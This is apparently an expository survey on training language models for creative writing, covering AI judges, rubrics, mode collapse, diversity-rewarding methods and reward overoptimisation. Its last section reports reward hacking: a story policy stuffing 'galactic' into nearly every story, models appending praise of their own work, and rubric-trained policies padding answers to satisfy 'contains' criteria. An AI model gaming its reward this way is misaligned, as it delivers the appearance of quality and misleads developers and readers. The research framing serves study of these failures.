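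The best version of the judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. The screenwriters chose the better story by criteria such as coherence, character consistency and dramatic impact, although the paper calls this agreement alignment with human creativity judgements.

The story writer was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. People compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts:

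| RLCS compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after fine-tuning only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The result against Gemini is the most striking, because Gemini wrote the explanations the judge first learned from. The win over ordinary GRPO is less informative, because GRPO's reward model was barely better than guessing. In separate tests, RLCS won 58.9% of comparisons against a version that weighted all verdicts equally, and 62.7% against a version that kept the shaping but used the Bradley–Terry reward. All these results measure overall quality, so a coherent but unoriginal story could have won many of the comparisons.

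### Scoring a story against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt. It lists 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The researchers, at Scale AI, used rubrics for medicine and science, but the same arithmetic works for fiction. Suppose someone asks for a story of under 500 words about a woman who returns a library book forty years late. A short rubric might look like this:

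| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She returns the book forty years late | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The story has fewer than 500 words | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The reader learns why she kept the book | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| The librarian is a distinct character | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| The ending refers to the book's contents | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The story avoids stating a moral | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

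Story A is competent but forgettable, and scores 4.6/4.6, or 1. Story B consists entirely of the library's reminders, which become stranger and more affectionate over forty years, and scores 3.2/4.6, or 0.70. The rubric's author hadn't imagined a story made of reminders, so no criterion rewards the idea and two penalise it. Adding a criterion such as "uses an inventive form" would also reward pointless gimmicks unless the judge could tell the difference, in which case the rubric would add little.

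*RLAC* (2025) describes the general problem that open-ended tasks can have too many relevant criteria to list, and that the best way to combine them depends on the prompt. It trains a critic to name one criterion that an output probably fails, then uses an outside tool to check whether the output fails it. For eight-sentence biographies, this gave slightly better factual precision than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. A critic could also suggest that a story's ending is sentimental, but no outside tool could confirm it.

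Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating. This worked better than adding up scores for each criterion, and for fiction it would at least let the judge reward Story B for its form. But the reward would depend more on the judge's taste.

Their medical results show that how well a rubric works depends on its source. Models trained with a simple 1–10 rating scored 23.9% on a set of health questions. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a good answer raised this to 32.0%, and rubrics based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as human-written rubrics (34.8%). For fiction, the reference would be an admired story, but a rubric based on one would tend to reward stories that resemble it.

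### The case for scaling up AI feedback

Developers who want to replace human judges can argue as follows:

1. AI judgements cost much less than human ones.
2. Models judge more consistently than people.
3. Their verdicts are close enough to people's.
4. So developers can collect far more judgements and lose little by training on them.

The strongest claim for AI feedback is that it costs less. Writers in the imitation study earned $7.50 for each judgement of quality, and at that rate, judging the 7,896 pairs in the greetings study would have cost about $59,000. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many teams new to the method use no human data. Direct scoring needs even more judgements, since 3,000 prompts with 16 outputs each, repeated five times, require 240,000. No developer could get that many from experts while a policy is training. But developers still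 have to pay some people to find out whether the AI judge is any good.

AI judges can be inconsistent. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 out of 1,000. Using both orders removes this bias, but consistent judgements can still be wrong.

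Their own judge shows the difference between consistency and validity. Taking a majority of eight votes should make its verdicts more consistent, but on one set of writing it raised accuracy only from 57.5% to 59.2%. If the votes had been independent, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, accuracy would have risen to about 66%. So the judge was mostly repeating the same mistakes, which don't average out during training as random ones do.

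Whether AI judgements are close enough to human ones depends on the task. Lee's team found little difference between human and AI labels for summaries and helpful dialogue. On stories, Claude and Gemini agreed with screenwriters only about 60% of the time. Average agreement also doesn't show where the disagreements lie. Suppose a judge agrees with readers on 90% of choices between two conventional stories, but on only 30% of choices between an unusual story and a conventional one. If a tenth of the pairs include an unusual story, overall agreement is 84%, but a policy trained on this judge would learn to avoid unusual stories.

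Agreement on a test set doesn't settle the question either, since in *Writing-Zero* the policy trained with the less accurate judge was at least as good as the one trained with the more accurate judge. A better test is to train the same policy once on human labels and once on AI labels, then ask people to compare the results. Lee's team did this, but none of the three creative studies did. Those three studies show that AI feedback can improve creative writing, but not how far it falls short of human feedback.

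### Self-preference and borrowed taste

An AI judge may also favour writing like its own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries of news articles better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, the models favoured it more strongly. A model could favour its own summary without bias if that summary were the best one, but Tutone and colleagues' judge favoured AI stories over human ones even though readers rated them about the same.

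GRPO compares each output's score with its group's average, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to every machine-written poem has no effect. A bonus does affect training when it favours some poems in the group over others. Suppose four equally good poems would each score 0.5, but the judge adds 0.2 to the one that sounds most like its own writing. Before any division by the standard deviation, that poem has an advantage of +0.15 and the others have −0.05, so the policy moves towards the judge's style.

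Self-preference doesn't always prevent improvement. In Lee's dialogue experiment with direct scoring, the judge was the same model the policy started from, and people still preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. But self-preference can also affect the evaluation. Gunjal's team used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to assess the trained models, so some of the improvement on open-ended health questions may reflect that model's preferences. The improvement of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more reliable evidence, because those questions have known answers.

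An AI judge is trained on text that people wrote, and often on people's stated preferences, so its verdicts on new poems extend older human judgements. Those verdicts can't show whether readers' tastes have changed since the judge was trained. For example, if chatbots repeatedly compare frost to a receipt for a year, readers may tire of the image, while a judge trained before then still rates it as fresh.

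### Keeping people involved

Developers can respond to these problems by calibrating the judge on a small set of expert verdicts. Suppose experts choose the longer of two stories half the time, while the judge chooses it 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, developers could correct this by subtracting 0.85 from the longer story's score in each comparison. However, they can correct only the biases they think to look for, and a small set gives rough estimates. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

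*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an April 2026 statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, describes work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including proofs that the combination can recover human preferences. The proofs depend on their assumptions, and Lee's team gained nothing from mixing the two kinds of label. RLCS is more encouraging, because its judge learned partly from screenwriters' choices and predicted new choices better than the larger general-purpose models did.

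Developers can also use a panel of models from different companies. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time. Their unanimous verdicts are right 77% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they have the same taste and so always agree. For models trained on much the same text, the accuracy of unanimous verdicts is probably somewhere in between. Keeping only unanimous verdicts, as RLCS does for its machine-labelled pairs, also removes stories on which tastes differ.

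Neither calibration nor a panel helps for long if the policy or its readers change, so developers still need fresh human labels, as in RLHF. Direct scoring avoids relying on a reward model trained on the policy's early work, but the judge's taste still dates from its own training. At $7.50 a judgement, having three writers compare 100 new pairs each week would cost $2,250. Some of these pairs should be chosen at random, not just from those on which the AI judges disagree, because a mistake that all the judges share appears only where they agree.

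## Why preferred outputs grow alike, and how to reward variety

Judges who see only one or two poems at a time can't tell whether a model writes almost the same poem for everyone, as in the example of the repeated receipt. They can judge the *novelty* of a single poem, but *diversity* is how much the outputs for one prompt differ from each other, so judging it requires seeing a set of them. A model can have either quality without the other. If it always compares frost to a receipt, its poems may be novel but have almost no diversity. Rotating through a hundred well-worn images would make them diverse but not novel.

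*Mode collapse* is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few kinds. One way to measure it is by how often two outputs for the same prompt match. If a model builds each poem around one of ten images, and uses them equally often, two poems share an image 10% of the time. Dividing 1 by 0.1 gives ten effective images. If the model instead uses one image 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, two poems match 81% of the time, which gives about 1.2 effective images, although the model uses eleven.

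### How training exaggerates a majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty for much of the collapse. They took the formula for the best policy under that penalty and worked out what it implies when people disagree about two outputs. If a share p of people prefer output y, the best policy writes it with a probability proportional to

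π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and β is the penalty's weight. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10.

Suppose a story can end with a reunion or with an unanswered letter. The starting model writes each ending half the time, and 60% of readers prefer the reunion. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the tenth power makes the reunion about 58 times as likely as the letter, so the best policy writes the reunion 98% of the time. If 80% of readers preferred the reunion, the best policy would write it 99.9999% of the time.

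According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, the policy almost always writes what a slight majority of readers prefers. If 52% of readers prefer the reunion, the policy writes it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01.

The exaggeration can be useful when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues used helpfulness and harmlessness data in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be noise. If so, always siding with the majority works like taking a vote. But readers who like unanswered letters aren't mistaken, and the policy produces the ending they like at most one time in fifty.

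The remedy these researchers propose, *Soft Preference Learning*, splits the KL penalty into its two parts. One part keeps the policy close to text that the starting model finds likely. The other rewards the policy's entropy, or how evenly it spreads its probability. Ordinary training gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and the best policy then becomes proportional to

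π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

For the two endings above, the result depends only on α:

| Weight on entropy (α) | Share of stories ending in a reunion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training with β = 0.1) | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At α = 1, the policy matches readers' preferences exactly, but the starting model has little influence. With β at 0.1, a text that was a million times less likely than another under the starting model becomes only four times less likely after training, if both get the same reward. The reward model therefore has to filter out nearly all the bad writing by itself. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall at high settings and that a value between the two extremes worked best.

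Developers can also try to restore variety after training by raising the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and both samples from a model trained with DPO were about a Dr. Amelia looking after her father. At a temperature of 1.4, the family relationship changed, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. A higher temperature makes every token a little more random, including the ones that hold a sentence together. Soft Preference Learning instead acts on the probabilities of whole stories, and its samples stayed readable.

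Some developers, such as the AgentMath team, leave out the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that training can then favour one output over another that is equally good, because a more common output appears in more of the samples and so gets more of the updates. Suppose a policy writes the reunion 40% of the time, the letter 20%, and a feeble ending in which it was all a dream 40%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the dream earns 0. Under the paper's equation, by the time the dream has fallen to 1%, the reunion has risen to 88% and the letter has fallen to 11%. The reunion has gone from twice as common as the letter to eight times as common, although no judge preferred it to the letter.

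### A taste for the familiar

So far, the judges have treated both endings fairly. But in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who compare texts systematically favour familiar ones, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They drew on cognitive psychology and checked for the bias in existing preference data. According to a later paper's summary, annotators tended to choose the response to which a base model (one that has only been pretrained) assigned a higher probability, even when both responses were equally correct.

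The bias can be written as an extra term in the reward:

r(y) = true quality of y + w × log π₀(y)

Here w measures how much judges like familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + w/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If two endings are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose the starting model writes the reunion 60% of the time and the letter 40%. With w at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the two probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, so the trained policy writes the reunion 77% of the time and the letter 23%. Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60/40. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) also widens the gap, because the exponent rises with w/β.

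This differs from exaggerating a majority preference, which starts from a real preference for one ending. Here, judges favor an ending because it is familiar, and which ending that is depends on what the model already tends to write. If judges choose that ending, training makes it even more common.

It is harder to tell how much of this preference is bias. Responses matched for correctness can still differ in quality in other ways, and a more predictable sentence is often clearer. Readers may be right to prefer predictable wording in an answer about baking bread, but the same preference works directly against originality in a poem.

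Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the training, asking the model to write out a set of possible answers with a probability for each. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why this might help. A model may be able to describe an even spread of choices without being able to produce one. When models in the study were asked to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

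### Where in training variety disappears

Robert Kirk and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence in 2023, when they found that RLHF made summaries less diverse, both among the outputs for one prompt and across different prompts. They found no meaningful difference in diversity when models followed general instructions.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the version from each stage. The researchers compared two lines with 7 billion parameters, Think and Instruct. Think learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and continued on data from a broader mixture of sources. Each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, and the researchers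 measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Think model lost most of its variety before it was trained on any comparisons, so neither the exaggeration of majority preferences nor its own judges' taste for the familiar can explain that loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to narrow data, since only two models had written the examples. Broader data restored some of the variety in the Instruct model. However, the researchers compared finished models whose data differed in several ways, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. The two models that wrote the examples had also been through post-training and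 may have passed on their habits.

On story prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the base model's 16 outputs amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for each of the two trained lines. A model judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A base model is easy to beat because it often doesn't do what the prompt asks, but the preference explains why developers accept the loss of variety. A third line, trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, kept nearly all its variety in stories. Its rewards had nothing to do with creative writing, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

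The trained models' wording became more varied as their stories became more alike. For Think, a measure based on distinct strings of words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

Other studies place the loss of variety elsewhere in training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared story continuations from successive versions of one model and found that every stage of post-training made them less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. These results are easier to reconcile if the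 data matters as much as the method.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training a model towards one kind of answer can also make it harder for users to get a different kind by asking. They trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice against the interests of a group, and then told them to answer from the other side. As training went on, the models followed that instruction less often, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer fitted it. Nobody has shown the same for poems, but a model trained heavily on rhymed verse might get worse at free verse even when a user asks for it.

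### Models that vary too much

Whether a model is too repetitive depends on the standard it is compared with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match. If people split 60/40 between two answers, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers match 96% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives 1.85, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people.

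On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. This extra variety may not be useful, because some of it could come from mistakes. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

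After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level of variety on all three surveys. With fewer examples, one model that had started close to the human level became much too repetitive before it recovered. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce a model's variety if the examples are numerous and as varied as the population they come from. Surveys meet this condition because thousands of people answer the same question. A collection with one poem per prompt doesn't meet it, because a single poem about frost can't show how varied poems about frost should be.

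### Rewarding what is rare and good

The most direct remedy is to reward rare outputs more. Sinha and colleagues divide each output's reward by the share of its group with the same outcome, then run GRPO as usual. Suppose three of four frost poems use the receipt and score 0.8, while the fourth uses a weak image and scores 0.3. Each receipt poem gets 0.8/0.75, or 1.07, and the weak poem gets 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Training would make the worst poem in the group more likely because it is the only one of its kind. The method worked on grid puzzles, problems with several valid hypotheses and molecule generation, where it is clear when two outcomes are the same. The paper doesn't test it on writing.

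*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by setting a standard of quality first. Its method, DivPO, changes only which pairs go into DPO. The policy writes a pool of outputs for a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then uses the rarest of the outputs near the top of the score range as the preferred one in the pair, and the most typical of those near the bottom as the rejected one.

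Suppose the pool contains these five frost poems, and the cut-off is 20% of the range from each end:

| Poem | Reward | How typical of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A graceful blanket of white | 0.90 | Very |
| A receipt for lost heat | 0.80 | Rare |
| Lace on a window | 0.50 | Fairly |
| A clumsy blanket of white | 0.30 | Very |
| Random letters | 0.20 | Rare |

The rewards span 0.7, so a poem counts as good at 0.76 or above and bad at 0.34 or below. Pairing the best poem with the worst would train the model to prefer the graceful blanket poem to random letters, which it hardly needs to learn. DivPO instead trains it to prefer the receipt poem to the clumsy blanket poem. This moves the model away from its most common image, and the receipt poem's reward is only 0.1 below the best poem's.

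DivPO rejects the most typical bad output, so the random letters never appear in a pair, and a rare kind of nonsense could go uncorrected. The researchers seem to have had a similar problem when they asked for made-up people with a name, a city and a job. They added ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to stop quality from falling.

On that task, the original Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, named its character Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO made the answers less varied, especially when the model kept training on its own new outputs. DivPO's answers were up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6% increase in the diversity of stories, with about the same win rates as standard methods. In one of the story tasks, however, the model wrote only five keywords for a story with a given title, which makes variety easy to count but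 leaves out nearly everything that makes a story good.

### Weighting the training pairs

John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed another change to DPO in 2025. They keep the usual pairs but multiply the loss for each one by δ, a score for how much the preferred text differs from the other texts for the same prompt:

loss = δ × ordinary DPO loss

A pair with δ at 0.6 then pushes the policy three times as hard as one with δ at 0.2.

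In effect, unusual texts get extra votes. In the earlier example, 60% of readers prefer the reunion. Suppose its δ is 0.20 and the letter's is 0.25. The weighted votes are then 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 for the reunion and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for the letter, which reduces the reunion's share from 60% to about 55%. With β at 0.1, the best policy still writes the reunion 86% of the time, compared with 98% without the weights. If the letter's δ were 0.30, the weighted votes would be equal and the policy would write both endings equally often. The method can therefore offset an exaggerated majority, but only if δ happens to be about the right size.

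*Creative Preference Optimization* extends the weight to four qualities. Ismayilzada and colleagues replace δ with

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the developer chooses each λ. They compute the four scores for the preferred response and rescale each one to between 0 and 1:

- **Diversity** is the response's average distance from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. A model turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings.
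- **Novelty** starts from the average distance between the words within the response. The score is the absolute difference between this number and the same number for all the preferred responses.
- **Surprise** is the response's perplexity under another language model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. It is high when that model would not have expected the text.
- **Quality** is the score from an existing general-purpose reward model.

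Suppose an odd but effective answer scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 on these measures, and a solid, conventional one scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If every λ is 1, their weights are 2.2 and 1.2, so the odd answer counts nearly twice as much. If the developer leaves out quality, the last measure, the weights are 1.8 and 0.4 and the odd answer counts four and a half times as much, so rewarding quality weakens the reward for being unusual.

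The team fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,275 examples, then trained them on 42,058 pairs from MuCE, the team's collection of human answers to creativity tests. Each version did best on the trait its weights emphasised. Adding quality to the weights improved quality but lowered the other scores. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs already gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o. Much of the benefit therefore came from the data rather than the weights.

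These weights depend on how human answers differ from each other, not on the policy's outputs. If people rarely compare frost to a receipt, that image gets a high weight and keeps it even after the policy has begun to use it in every poem. DivPO scores the policy's own outputs, so it can detect this repetition when it samples a new pool during training.

People judged only one task, sentence completion, with four prompts. In 320 comparisons, they tended to find the new models' answers more creative. The version that left out quality beat every rival, including GPT-4o, and the version with all four criteria did slightly less well. But if the researchers divided the comparisons evenly among five versions and four rivals, each pairing had only 16, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

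Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that the new models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't invite them. They didn't measure how often this happened. One likely source is the data, which includes tests of malevolent creativity, where people think up original ways to do harm. The loss may also contribute, since a safe answer is often the expected one.

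### Borrowing variety from the base model

Base models keep much of the variety that post-training removes, but they follow requests badly. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, August 2026) teaches a post-trained model to write like its base model some of the time. The two models write each training example together. The base model supplies words at points where many continuations are plausible, and the post-trained model supplies the punctuation and the more predictable words. A pair of markers surrounds each stretch by the base model. After fine-tuning on 12,000 such examples, the post-trained model learns to insert the markers itself and to write more freely between them.

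They compared this with Creative Preference Optimization on stories by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Model | Effective number of different stories | Difference in plot structure | Relevance to the prompt (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.91 | 0.37 | 3.99 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 3.85 | 0.51 | 3.09 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 0.55 | 3.39 |

Both methods made the stories more varied and less relevant. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method because it was trained on psychological tests, most of them much shorter than a story. CreativeInstruct's results depend on the model. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, plots varied only a little more than before, and the score from the Writing Quality Reward Model fell from 7.4 to 6.3.

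Sahu and colleagues also showed each judge five stories from each model side by side, so the judge could see repetition. None of the other studies of creative writing described so far did this. For a prompt about the only person who remembers yesterday, three of the original model's stories opened with the narrator waking to "an eerie silence". The judges found CreativeInstruct's set more creative 70.3% of the time, but more diverse only 57.4% of the time. With 50 prompts, the diversity result could be chance. Such a weak result is odd for a method designed to increase diversity, and it suggests that the judges were also responding to something else in the stories.

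The three judges agreed on quality less often than would be expected by chance, with a kappa of −0.17 on the 14 prompts they all rated. The researchers therefore dropped the human quality ratings and relied on automatic scores, so the study doesn't show whether readers would think the extra creativity was worth any loss of quality.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also starts from the base model, but trains it further on varied creative writing before any reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that the breadth of the data matters. The method does require enough good writing to train on.

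### Do the measures capture creativity?

All these remedies need a measure of variety or originality, but a bad poem can score high on each of the measures above. Random letters have very high perplexity. A shopping list submitted as a poem about frost gets an excellent diversity score because it is far from every real poem about frost. The novelty score ignores the direction of the difference, so an answer whose words are all unusually similar, such as "Cold, colder, coldest, cold", can look as novel as one that ranges widely.

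Adding the scores makes this worse because high scores on other measures can offset a zero, which is why Simonton multiplied his three qualities. A random string could total 3 out of 4 despite scoring 0 for quality. In Creative Preference Optimization, the human ratings provide some protection, because only the preferred response in each pair gets a weight, and people seldom prefer random letters.

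That protection disappears when developers use the same measures to grade the trained model. A model that had learned to write strangely would score well whether or not anyone liked the result. Each version did best on the measure used to train it, which shows that the training worked as designed but is only weak evidence of creativity. The human comparisons are better evidence, though there were few of them.

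Sahu and colleagues tried to get closer to what readers notice by measuring differences in plot. A language model reduces each story to a diagram of characters, places and events, and estimates how many changes would turn one diagram into another. If two diagrams have 20 parts each and differ by five changes, the distance is 5/20, or 0.25. In a test on 100 pairs, this measure was better than the usual ones at ranking a story with swapped synonyms as nearly the same, a story told in reverse order as more different, and an unrelated story as most different. It improves on them by not rewarding new names for old characters, but it doesn't measure whether a change such as reversing the order makes the story better.

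Developers can instead count variety only among outputs that are good enough. Karouzos and colleagues did this for tasks with checkable answers. On requests with precise requirements, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they looked only at correct outputs, so the models had lost some of the different ways to meet the requirements. On one set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety had been wrong answers.

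Readers would have to judge which stories are good. The base Olmo model wrote the equivalent of seven different stories for each prompt and the trained models wrote fewer than three, but nobody counted how many of those were good. If only two of the base model's seven were good and all of a trained model's were, training would have given readers slightly more good stories to choose from.

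## When the reward rises and the work does not improve

Training can keep raising a policy's learned reward, which stands in for the quality of its writing, after readers have stopped noticing any improvement, and even while the writing gets worse. This is called *overoptimisation*.

Mode collapse is a different problem from overoptimisation. A policy has collapsed if it gives everyone the same poem about frost, even if the poem is good. A policy can also overoptimise without losing variety, for example by writing a hundred different poems that are all crammed with grand, meaningless words.

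Every reward model makes mistakes, and some do little harm while the outputs that trigger them are rare. Overoptimisation can occur when the reward model overrates those outputs, because training then makes them common.

### Picking the best of many poems

*Best-of-n selection* can raise the reward without improving the work, even though it involves no training. The policy writes n poems, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

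Suppose 1% of a policy's frost poems are hollow, meaning that they string together impressive phrases without making sense. The reward model scores these above all the others but ranks the other 99% perfectly. Given two random poems, it goes wrong only when exactly one is hollow, so its accuracy is 98%. Suppose also that hollow poems have a quality of 0 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

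| Poems to choose from (n) | KL distance | Chance that the pick is hollow | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 0.08 |

The picked poem's average reward rises with every row, but its quality peaks when there are about nine or ten poems to choose from. Choosing from 64 is little better than taking the first poem, and choosing from 256 is much worse. The reward model is equally accurate in every row. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the general point that what matters is the reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring outputs.

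The second column shows how far selection has moved the poems users get from those the policy normally writes:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the policy's possible poems that score lower than a given poem. Selection multiplies that poem's probability by n × u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 poems all have to score lower. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the picked poems, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Over the picked poems, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The derivation assumes that no two poems have the same reward.

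### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring this curve with real readers would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the readers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of outputs. They then used a small model's rewards to select outputs or to train a language model, and scored the results with the large model.

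The large model's scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.28, choosing the best of 4 outputs improves the true score by 0.62, the best of 64 by 0.89 and the best of 60,000 by only 0.36. The researchers settled on the first formula after trying up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

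Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose a poem's reward is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A poem whose reward is 2 points above average will then have a true quality about 1 point above average, in expectation. Choosing poems with higher rewards would still improve quality, but only half as much as the rewards suggest. A fall requires something else, such as a type of bad output that the reward model consistently overrates.

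Reward models with more parameters or more training data were less prone to overoptimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Larger policies did not overoptimise more. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so a distance of 3.2 isn't comparable between the two methods. The prompts were general instructions and the simulated readers never disagreed, so the fitted numbers don't apply to poems.

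Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the law and used a large reward model in place of human judges.

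### Longer training on stories

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the prompts from *LitBench*, using a reward model trained on the forum's votes. At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. *LitBench* had corrected the votes for length, but that couldn't protect against a preference nobody had thought of. The policy had both exploited that preference and collapsed onto one theme. The benchmark doesn't use human readers, so the fall in quality is less certain than the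 spread of "galactic".

Other projects have found different habits. Jia and colleagues noticed that some writing models add explanations or praise of their own work after the text. Compared with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, these additions were on average more than three times as long in the policy trained with their scalar reward model, and less than half as long in the one trained with their generative reward model. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts, reports stock openings, passages repeated with slight changes and unnecessary, sophisticated-sounding keywords.

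Rubrics have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, while 8.6% went to criteria such as avoiding something or being correct. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second kind. A fiction rubric like this might reward sensory detail and a clear theme, and a policy could satisfy it by adding more of both even when the story already had too much.

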